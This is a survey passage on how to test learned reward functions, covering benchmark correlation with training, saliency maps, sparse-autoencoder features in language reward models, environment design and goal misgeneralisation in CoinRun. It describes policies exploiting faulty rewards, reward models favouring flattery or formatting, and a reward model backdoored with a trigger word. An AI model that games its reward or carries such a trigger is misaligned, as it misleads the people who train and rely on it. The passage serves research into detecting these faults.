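The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but above a score of about 50, a higher score brought no further benefit in training. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet they hardly improved the language model. Among the 14 reward models that scored above 49, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. The five mismatched reward models account for most of that correlation. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base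 model, so a fairly small difference in ancestry was enough to spoil the training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

The PPO results are also biased upward, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs. This is a fair way to measure how much a reward model can help, but it hides any later decline, which a tester looking for exploitable errors most needs to see.

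Best-of-N can give a different result from training for two reasons. First, it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for it, however little the scores vary. Second, it stays close to what the language model already writes. With 16 samples, an overrated answer that the model writes once in a million attempts can be chosen at most 16 times in a million, whereas reinforcement learning can make the model write it almost every time. Best-of-N takes little compute and is a good test for a reward model that someone will use to choose among samples, and for discarding very bad reward models, but passing it is weak evidence that a reward model will withstand training.

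### Accurate verdicts for the wrong reasons

More recently, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor than accuracy. In *R-Align*, they studied reward models that write out a judgement before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When they used each model to train a copy of the same language model, the reward rose steadily for both copies. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

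The written judgements differed more than the verdicts did. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but only because it has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues found that, on the benchmark HelpSteer3, the reason did not match a reference explanation in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models they used to train a language model, accuracy correlated with the trained model's average result at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases with both a correct verdict and a matching reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

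Those last figures are impressive, but they come from a small group of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give matching reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The reason a reward model writes may also not be what determined its verdict, so it could learn to mention sympathy and still favor lists.

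A benchmark may also predict training results better if it tests the quality that ultimately matters. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, pair an answer that meets a particular user's needs with one that ignores them. They report that scores on their benchmark correlate better with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks of personal preferences. But they judged the resulting answers by the same kind of personal criteria they used to build the pairs, so the correlation may not hold for other qualities.

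### Cost, luck and failed training

Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues used 16 graphics processors for two days, or 768 processor-hours per policy, whereas scoring a typical reward model of 8 billion parameters on their benchmark took about eight minutes. One policy per reward is seldom enough. If a frozen reward causes one in five new policies to fail, a test with three policies will miss the problem 51 per cent of the time, and a test with five will miss it 33 per cent of the time. Learning ten rewards, as McKinney and colleagues did for each budget, measures the reliability of a reward-learning method, but a developer who plans to reuse one particular reward needs to train many new policies on that reward.

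A relearner may behave badly because the reward is wrong or because its training failed. The tester can narrow down the cause by scoring runs of both the sampler and the relearner with the frozen reward. If the relearner behaves worse but scores higher, the reward gives higher scores to the wrong behaviour, as in the three Atari games. If the relearner scores lower, training failed to find behaviour that the reward scores more highly. The reward may still be partly responsible, because it may give a new policy too little guidance, as Razin and colleagues' compressed reward did.

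A policy retrained from scratch can also do well on a faulty reward. Suppose the delivery robot's reward responds to the green door of room A and not to the room itself. As long as no other room has a green door, every new policy that maximises the reward will go to room A, and its true return will be perfect. A tester would have to repaint the doors to discover the mistake. Retraining can expose a spurious feature if the policy can produce that feature by itself. For example, a car rewarded for its dashboard light can keep the light on by braking all the time.

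When a retrained policy fails, its return does not show which feature caused the failure. A car that brakes constantly might be getting reward for the brake light, for low speed or for the distance to the car in front, and all three change together whenever it brakes.

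## Inspecting what a reward model responds to

If every policy trained on a learned reward brakes too much, a tester can examine the reward itself to find out why. Inspection methods measure how strongly the learned reward depends on each part of the input, such as the pixels that show the dashboard light. They can identify a particular feature without needing the true reward. Their main weakness is that the learned reward may depend heavily on a feature that has no effect on the resulting behaviour.

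### Saliency maps and edited inputs

A gradient saliency map shows how much the reward would change if each number in the input changed slightly. For a reward R and an input xᵢ, such as the brightness of one pixel, the map displays the size of ∂R/∂xᵢ. Suppose a driving reward is

R = 3 × light + 0.2 × gap,

where light is 1 when the dashboard light is on and gap is the distance in metres to the car in front. The gradients are 3 and 0.2, so the light stands out. But widening the gap by 20 metres changes the reward by 4, more than the light ever can. Gradients describe only small changes, and they are easiest to compare when all inputs use the same scale, as pixels do.

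An occlusion map shows how much the score changes when each region of the image is blurred in turn. The blur hides an object's exact position or its motion. Michaud and colleagues found gradients more useful when single pixels carry the information, and occlusion more useful when objects cover blocks of pixels. They also tried four more elaborate techniques, which worked poorly on their rewards.

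Neither kind of map shows how the highlighted region affects the reward. If a map highlights a ball, the reward may depend on the ball's position, its direction or just its presence. Michaud and colleagues therefore use maps to form a hypothesis and edited inputs to test it. An edited input takes longer to prepare than a map, but it shows whether the reward goes up or down and by how much.

### A reward for the absence of a goal

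Michaud and colleagues first applied this procedure to an 11 by 11 grid. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers a goal block, and 0 otherwise. In each run, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They fitted a network directly to the true reward on an expert's transitions, which should be easier than learning from people's judgements. The network received images from before and after each move.

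Applying the true rule requires both images, the first to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent now covers it. But the saliency map highlighted almost nothing in the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 otherwise. This rule agrees with the true one on all the training transitions, because the goal could disappear only when the agent covered it. The researchers used three hand-made transitions to tell the two rules apart.

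| Edited transition | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Large negative number |

The third edit also refined the hypothesis. A rule that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot produce a large negative number, so the network was apparently subtracting something for each visible goal block.

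This apparently serious fault did little harm in the next experiment. Michaud and colleagues built a grid with a goal in both corners and trained new policies there on the learned reward. That reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Even so, these policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Covering one of two goals still reduces the number of visible goals, so the agent receives more for reaching a goal than for staying away.

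Michaud and colleagues then describe an environment where the same fault would be disastrous, because it contains an object that removes every goal block from the grid when the agent reaches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to this object and earn a true return of 0. They did not run this experiment, but the prediction follows directly from the rule they had found. A tester who knew only that the two-goal policy had succeeded would have had no reason to try such an object.

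### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues trained networks for two Atari games to predict from the four latest frames whether the player had just scored. The occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, and the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game.

The difference comes from when each game updates its score display. Seaquest updates it in the same frame for which the network has to predict the reward, so the network only needs to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display from the images, the Breakout predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

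They then trained policies for 10 million steps, with and without the display. The learned rewards came from images that included the display. All returns below use the true reward.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

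Without the display, the return from the learned Seaquest reward fell by 24 per cent. This is weak evidence that depending on the display did harm, because the return from the true reward fell by 47 per cent. In Breakout, where the learned reward ignored the display, its return fell by 37 per cent. Michaud and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so luck in training may explain much of the variation. The occlusion map correctly predicted which reward's outputs would change, but not which policy's return would fall more.

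They recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games, as Ibarz and colleagues had already done. Otherwise a method can appear to have learned the game when it has only learned to detect changing digits.

### Why maps highlight harmless differences

A saliency map gives equal weight to every change in the score, whether or not it affects the best policy. For example, multiplying a reward by 100 makes every gradient 100 times larger but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change the best policy while barely altering the map.

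Potential shaping causes the same problem. Suppose a driving reward includes shaping with a potential of 3 when the dashboard light is on and 0 when it is off. With a discount of 0.9, turning the light on adds 2.7 to the reward, each further step with the light on adds −0.3, and turning it off adds −3. A map will highlight the light, and painting the light out of an image will change the score, which seems to confirm the map. Both results are false alarms, because shaping terms cancel over a whole run and no policy gains anything by turning on the light.

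Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest removing such shaping before looking at the reward. Their method searches for the potential Φ that makes an equivalent reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards,

average of |R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)|,

which favours rewards that are zero on most transitions. Another penalises differences between successive rewards and so favours smooth changes over time. The method only needs to query the learned reward, so it works whatever is inside.

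The delivery robot's shaped reward shows what the first measure does.

| Transition | Shaped reward | Simplified equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dock | 3.4 | 0 |
| Enter room A | 4 | 5 |
| Enter room B | −1 | 0 |
| Enter room C | −6 | −5 |

The absolute values of the shaped rewards add up to 14.4, and those of the simplified rewards to 10, the smallest total possible with any potential. The simplified rewards make it clear that only the choice of room matters and that A is best. The original rewards of 0, 10, 5 and 0 add up to 15, so the simplest version by this measure need not be the one the designer wrote.

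Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. They obscured simple rewards, such as 1 for a single goal square, with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. The method reliably recovered rewards close to the originals. It helped less with rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations, which still looked noisy. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the method removed all the clutter from shaped versions of the true reward. It also made the learned rewards much simpler, but again left some noise. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

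This makes the simplified reward a better starting point for a saliency map. In the driving example, the search could entirely cancel the light's harmless contribution but not a bonus of 3 for every step with the light on, so a real incentive to keep braking would remain visible. Jenner and Gleave suggest choosing potentials that simplify the gradients themselves, but they did not test this.

The simplified reward may be misleading about what training will produce, because two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easily a policy learns from them. In large environments, Jenner and Gleave used sampled transitions to choose the potential and draw the plots. If the transitions come from an expert's runs, the plot cannot show a fault in a place the expert never visits.

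### Comparing alternative runs

A person may find it easier to compare two runs than to interpret a highlighted image. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate pairs of short runs that start in the same state and then diverge. The user sees both runs and the average reward per step for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user may suspect that the reward penalises swerving. Because the alternative run comes from actions in the simulator, it cannot contain impossible situations, as hand-edited images sometimes do.

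Most possible alternatives are uninformative, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two runs receive very different rewards.
- **Proximity:** the runs are otherwise similar.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from those the user has already seen.
- **State importance:** the runs diverge where the trained policy strongly prefers some actions to others.
- **Realisticness:** the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, so a policy trained on the reward might plausibly produce it.
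- **Sparsity:** both runs are short.

The program rescales each criterion to between 0 and 1, adds them up with adjustable weights, and searches for the pair with the highest total. The more thorough of two search methods tries every state of the original run as a starting point. It builds a tree of possible actions from each state, estimates the value of each branch by simulating random continuations, and extends the run with the most promising action until it chooses to stop. The faster method departs from the original run three times and then lets the trained policy continue.

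Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a small simulated burning building, where the true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They used AIRL to learn a reward from 1,000 expert runs, trained a policy on that reward, and generated alternatives to the policy's runs. In place of a human user, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs to predict the learned reward from 46 hand-chosen features of each run, such as the average distance to the nearest person. They then tested its predictions on new pairs.

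The simulated user's predictions correlated at most 0.60 with the learned reward, so they explained no more than 36 per cent of its variation. The simulated user learned the most from pairs produced by the tree search and much less from pairs produced by random actions. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the faster method. Of the six criteria, weighting validity more heavily was most strongly associated with better predictions, while weighting sparsity more heavily hardly helped. Wehner and colleagues warn that people may need short runs more than a neural network does, since people can compare only a few features at once.

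The experiment covers one learned reward in one environment, without human participants. It measures whether the simulated user can predict the learned reward, rather than whether a person would notice that the reward is wrong. A search that favours high-scoring alternatives could help a person notice, because a run that scores higher but looks worse is direct evidence of a fault. But the pairs start from states that the trained policy visits, and those from the tree search lasted fewer than three steps on average, so the pairs could easily miss a goal-destroying object on the other side of a grid.

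### Features inside language reward models

A language model represents each word or word fragment internally as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, its activations. Single activations seldom have a clear meaning because the network stores many concepts in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds x from them:

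z = max(0, Wx + b), and x̂ = Vz + c.

In a common version, training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. They can then ablate it by setting it to zero and letting the rest of the reward model compute a new score. Ablation tests whether the feature affects the score but does not prove that its name is right, so a tester also needs to edit the text and check that the score changes as the name implies.

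In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) used both tests on a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers, used a fast approximation to find the 300 with the largest estimated effects on the reward, and then ablated these one at a time. Several of the influential features had little to do with quality. The reward went down for web addresses, repeated text and the words "I don't know", and up when the assistant thanked the user or conceded that the user was right.

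Edited answers confirmed many of these effects. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. However, ablating the relevant features usually removed only part of the difference, and a gap remained even after Riggs and Brinkmann ablated the five most influential web-address features. Features that seemed to represent famous names and films failed the editing test. The search also used only the 2,000 training pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000.

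*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests features by altering the training data. Shi and colleagues looked for features that were much more active in the answers people preferred than in those they rejected, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant each feature was to safety, and they kept 32 with the highest rating. They used these features to find the training pairs that taught safety most clearly, reversed the labels on a small share of them and trained new reward models. Safety scores fell substantially, while scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed. This confirms that the features identify influential training data, but not that the original reward model used them to compute its scores. The procedure is also poorly suited to finding spurious features, because the GPT-4o step is meant to discard features unrelated to safety, even when they distinguish preferred answers from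 rejected ones.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started from known failures and looked for their internal causes. The experimenters reversed the preferences of four reward models by rewording answers, by adding a reassuring sentence to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, or, in a deliberately corrupted model, by inserting a trigger word. They then used a classifier to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For reworded answers in one of the reward models, the classifier was right 94.6 per cent of the time using sparse features and 50.9 per cent using the raw activations, which is about the same as guessing.

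Suppressing the features that the edits had activated most was a direct test of their influence. It restored about 95 per cent of the preferences that the trigger word had reversed, but only 11 to 65 per cent of those reversed by rewording or added sentences. It also lowered one reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 83 to below 60, so the suppressed features must also have carried useful information. The classifier is a promising way to detect kinds of edits that a tester already knows about, but the edits themselves, rather than the sparse features, revealed the original failures.

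Some faults may not correspond to a single feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models, including preferences for long, flattering or overconfident answers and for the styles of particular language models. Linear changes to a reward model's internal activity could correct some of these biases but not others. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to find attributes that affect the score, then adjusts only the final layer, which turns the activations into a reward. This improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, averaged across five reward models, though these gains do not establish that each attribute was labelled correctly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model from the start, so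 that a developer can trace each score to a small number of features.

### Whether reading the answers would do as well

A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's work asked whether the autoencoder was necessary. A developer could instead read high-scoring answers, notice that many contain "thank you", add those words to other answers and see whether the scores rise. The reader noted that AI companies already find strong spurious features this way, including answer length. Riggs replied that sparse features help isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final full stop, and the features can reveal that second change. This argument is reasonable, but Riggs and Brinkmann did not compare the two approaches.

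Another reader counted words in the training data. When only one of the two answers contained a web address beginning with "https://", people had preferred the answer without it in 940 cases and the answer with it in 199. From this count, one could have guessed that the reward model might penalise web addresses. The evidence for "I don't know" was weaker, at 230 cases to 165, and the phrase would probably not have stood out from the count alone.

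He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured how often explanations based on reading the answers are right. They gave GPT-4o pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked and asked which behaviours explained the ranking. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. For three reward models, 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed, compared with about 25 per cent if the edits had moved scores up or down at random. They also trained smaller language models on the results of such tests, and 38 to 48 per cent of those models' explanations passed.

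Some correct explanations may have failed because the edit changed something else in the answer, but the low figures are still a good reason to test a plausible explanation before trusting it. An explanation that passes the test does not by itself reveal a fault, since the behaviour may deserve a higher score. He and colleagues still had to pick out the behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality.

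A developer can also search the human judgements for spurious features before training a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* used sparse autoencoders to find which preferences each of seven human feedback datasets can measure and which ones the annotators expressed. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the answers in RewardBench 2 without specifying in advance what to look for. It found that length and formatting helped distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and that apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the label on safety questions.

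These searches find features that a reward model could learn from the data, but they don't show which ones it learned. Some of the features are legitimate, since a good answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal. To find out whether a reward model favours the refusal or the apology, a tester has to compare its scores for answers that refuse without apologising and answers that apologise but then comply.

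## Changing the environment to expose a faulty reward

A tester who has no particular feature in mind can use a program to search for an environment that exposes a fault. The program keeps several rewards that fit the data about equally well and looks for an environment in which their best policies behave differently. A person then decides which behaviour is right, and that judgement is evidence against the rewards that favour the other behaviour. The person must be able to recognise good behaviour but does not need to know the true reward.

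### A path across the grass

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across paved yards and always takes the shortest route. Reward 1 subtracts 1 per step. Reward 2 subtracts 1 per step and another 5 for each cell of grass. In a yard without grass, each route has the same return under both rewards, so watching the robot there cannot distinguish them. The tester adds a yard with a short path across one grass cell and a longer path around it. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

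| Path | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 4 steps, 1 grass cell | −4 | −9 |
| Long: 7 steps, no grass | −7 | −7 |

Reward 1 leads to the short path and reward 2 to the long one. If the user intended reward 2, a robot trained on reward 1 has a regret of 2. If the user intended reward 1, a robot trained on reward 2 has a regret of 3.

Adding grass makes the two rewards disagree only if the long path has between 5 and 8 steps. If it has 10, the robot crosses the grass under both. The person's answer also gives only a range for the penalty. Someone who prefers the 7-step path must think that a cell of grass is at least as bad as 3 steps, but the penalty could be 3 or 50. Yards with other path lengths would narrow the range.

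A tester can check a finished reward in the same way. She fits several alternative rewards to the same data, for instance by training the same network from different random initial weights, and then looks for an environment where the policy that is best under the finished reward has high regret under the alternatives.

### Environments altered by hand

In early experiments of this kind, researchers chose the changes to the environment themselves. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and tested whether its rewards still worked after the environment changed. On the project's web page, they compare judging a learned reward in its training environment to "testing on your training set".

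They were mainly worried about rewards that have the old transition dynamics built into them, like the reward for the robot with two buttons. Their remedy was to split the network's output into

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of potential shaping and can absorb such shaping during training. Afterwards, only g serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, its states are linked closely enough, and training has fully succeeded.

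One test moved a maze wall so that the agent had to go round it on the other side. The other shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated ant. New policies were trained in the altered environments, and their true return was measured and averaged over five runs.

| What guided the policy | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
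| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The reward that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow its old route, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward worked almost perfectly in the maze, but on the ant it produced less than half the return that the true reward did. A state-only reward can also fail in the original environment, as the state-only AIRL reward did in PointMaze before anyone moved the wall.

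### Letting a program choose

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-picked alteration with a search. Their program gives each candidate reward R a probability and chooses the environment T that achieves

max over T of [ min over π of E(regret of π in T under R) ],

where E averages over the candidates. For each environment, the program finds the policy that is the best compromise between the candidates. It then picks the environment in which even this compromise has the highest expected regret.

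If the two rewards are equally probable in the yard with the 7-step path, crossing the grass has an expected regret of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and going round has (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the lowest expected regret is 1. It is also 1 for a 6-step path, 0.5 for paths of 5 or 8 steps, and 0 for all other lengths. The program would therefore choose a path of 6 or 7 steps. A disagreement between the rewards that could not affect any sensible route would not influence its choice.

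Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this in a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The program could move the walls, and it received two expert demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, the learned reward showed all three goals and most of the lava. Demonstrations in a single maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. Demonstrations in three random mazes also failed to reveal some of the goals.

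For larger tasks, they used AIRL to learn a separate candidate reward from the demonstrations in each environment. The program could choose from 20 environments, and every method received 50 demonstrations in total. They then trained new policies on the final rewards in ten environments that no method had used. The results are scaled so that a random policy's true return is 0 and an expert's is 100.

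| Task | Environments chosen by search | Chosen at random | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Demonstrations in several environments clearly helped in Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing those environments by search did not. Search did better in the maze and in Swimmer, though in both cases by less than twice the standard error of the difference. Swimmer was also a poor test of transfer because the altered environments did not require new behaviour. A policy that copied the expert's actions from the original environment scored 130 in them.

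The search is expensive because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cheaper rule for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond to a small change v in the weights. In a yard without grass, changing the grass penalty has no effect, so demonstrations there carry no information about it. The rule favours environments with a high value of

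max over v of [ information about v in the new environment / information about v collected so far ].

The calculation reuses policies the learning method has already computed. With 100 random mazes to choose from, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by a closely related rule worked as well as 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. Villin and colleagues also generated sets of ten environments and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 others. When only some of the ten resembled each other, the largest regret (times 100) was 12.6 with the new rule, 16.5 with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method and 19.6 with the environments taken in turn. When all ten differed about equally, the three figures were between 2.9 and 3.3, so choosing carefully made little difference.

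Kleine Buening and colleagues regard mazes in which the expert cannot reach any goal as a waste of a demonstration, but Villin and colleagues' rule often selects them. Their simulated expert moves at random when no goal is within reach, which reveals that all the reachable squares are equally valuable. That inference depends on the assumed form of the expert's randomness. A person in an impossible maze might stand still or keep pushing against a wall, and the program could wrongly infer a preference from this.

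Other recent work takes the environments as given. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) learns a single reward from demonstrations in two versions of a task, such as a simulated robot assisting a person, and uses it to learn the correct behaviour in a third version.

### Finding edge cases for a designer

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, search for environments in which a reward that an engineer has written needs correcting. The engineer writes a reward that works in the environments she has looked at. The program treats it as evidence about what she wants and proposes another environment, and she revises the reward. The evidence model is

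P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces),

where the return covers only the environments the engineer considered, and β expresses how reliable she is. If she looked only at paved yards and wrote reward 1, then reward 2 remains just as likely to be what she wants, because both produce the same routes there. Suppose she then sees the yard with the 7-step path and writes a reward that sends the robot round the grass. With β = 1, and only the two paths to consider, she would do this 88 per cent of the time if reward 2 were true and 5 per cent of the time if reward 1 were. Starting from equal odds, the probability of reward 2 rises to 95 per cent.

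The program chooses the environment with the largest expected reduction in the entropy (uncertainty) of its probability distribution over the true reward. It represents this distribution with 500 sampled rewards and compares 64 randomly drawn environments at a time. Each comparison requires solving 32,000 planning problems, which took about four minutes because the simulated car was simple enough to plan for many cases at once. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method would be impractical if each problem required reinforcement learning.

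The test case is a car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and distance to other cars. Varying the starting positions gave about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. The search was compared with random choice and with a measure of difficulty that is high when cars and cones are close by.

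He and Dragan simulated the designers, so they knew the true reward and could calculate regret on 500 deployment environments. The search led to lower regret than either alternative over nine rounds of revision, from six starting environments. The environments it proposed also had the highest regret relative to the deployment average, although it chose them to maximise information, not to find failures. Some of them seemed easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

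He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so He and Dragan measured how often the car broke seven rules, such as those against colliding, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the search caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched and rated the behaviour that their current rewards produced in each proposed environment. By these ratings, the search found failures more effectively than the difficulty measure did.

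Several of the worst-rated runs broke none of the seven rules, though in some the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, would not have found these runs. However, the deployment environments came from a narrower range of starting positions than the development ones, so the experiment did not test the method on situations outside the range it could search.

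### Showing a person imagined behaviour

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues construct the revealing situation itself instead of choosing from a list. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on runs of a random policy. It then uses this model to generate imaginary runs for a person to label, transition by transition, as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of run:

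- runs on which several reward networks, trained on the same labels, disagree
- runs with the highest predicted reward, in case the networks overrate something
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the networks treat as unsafe
- runs that differ most from those already labelled

For each kind, the program searches for the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how well the run fits the description, p is the run's probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism matters. After each batch of labels, the program retrains the networks and searches again.

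In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left corner of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training and in the upper right during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that could get feedback only on runs in the training environment. Those methods never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The reward learned by ReQueST correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

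The task favoured ReQueST because runs from the training start rarely came near the trap. A fairer comparison used the same environment model but drew the imaginary runs at random. Learning the reward from random runs was slower in this task and in a handwritten-digit recognition task, but the results were clearly worse only in a car-racing game. ReQueST's advantage in the trap task therefore came more from leaving the training environment than from searching for particular runs.

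The best realism setting also varied by task. In the trap task, the agent succeeded only when the program could place it anywhere, including positions it could not have reached in the time available. In the racing game, it did best with runs that were possible under the environment model. All the users in these experiments were simulated and labelled even the strangest images correctly, which a person might not do.

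### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can fail in an altered environment even when its reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, as the researchers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

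Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the policy remains competent but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level also led agents to find coins anywhere.

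Suppose the reward is a network fitted to people's judgements of clips from the original levels. The network may have learned to reward getting the coin or reaching the end, and in either case the old policy may run past a moved coin. To find out which one the network rewards, the tester can use the frozen reward to score two complete runs from the same start, and then train a new policy in the altered levels.

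| What the learned reward pays 10 for | Score for taking the moved coin | Score for passing it and reaching the end | New policy trained in altered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 0 | Goes to the coin |
| The end of the level | 0 | 10 | Goes to the end |

Taking the coin stops the run, so a run that takes it away from the end of the level earns nothing from a reward for reaching the end. Comparing complete runs from the same start avoids false alarms from potential shaping. Retraining adds evidence about behaviour, but it has to be done in the altered levels, because in the original ones even a perfect reward could produce another policy that runs to the end. A new policy can also succeed when trained on a faulty reward, as it did in the grid with two goals, so the tester also needs the reward's scores for the runs.

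She should also make sure that she is reading the reward and not the *critic*, a network that many training methods use to predict how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Anyone who mistook these predictions for the reward would have wrongly concluded that the reward was faulty. The policy did not have the same error. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it, although the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall.

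Counting coins can also mislead, because an agent that ignores them will still run into some by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected slightly more coins than a baseline of this kind, but the paper notes that the agent may just have been better at surviving.

### Faults that the search misses

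The search can find only faults on which its candidate rewards disagree. If the user dislikes mud as much as grass, and neither reward includes a term for mud, the robot will go through a puddle in every yard under both rewards. Adding networks that share a spurious feature does not help. The guarantee that Villin and colleagues prove has a similar gap. It includes an error term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce that error.

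ReQueST's search for the highest predicted reward can find some faults that all the networks share, because it does not depend on the networks disagreeing. If the highest-scoring run showed a car braking constantly to keep its dashboard light on, a person would see that something was wrong. But if the networks merely failed to penalise something rare, the highest-scoring runs would still look good, and the person would not notice the fault.

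An alteration may also create a situation that cannot occur. The program by He and Dragan could propose roads on which another car drives straight into a traffic cone, because they had not excluded such cases. Correcting the reward for such a road takes time that the tester could have spent on a more likely situation.

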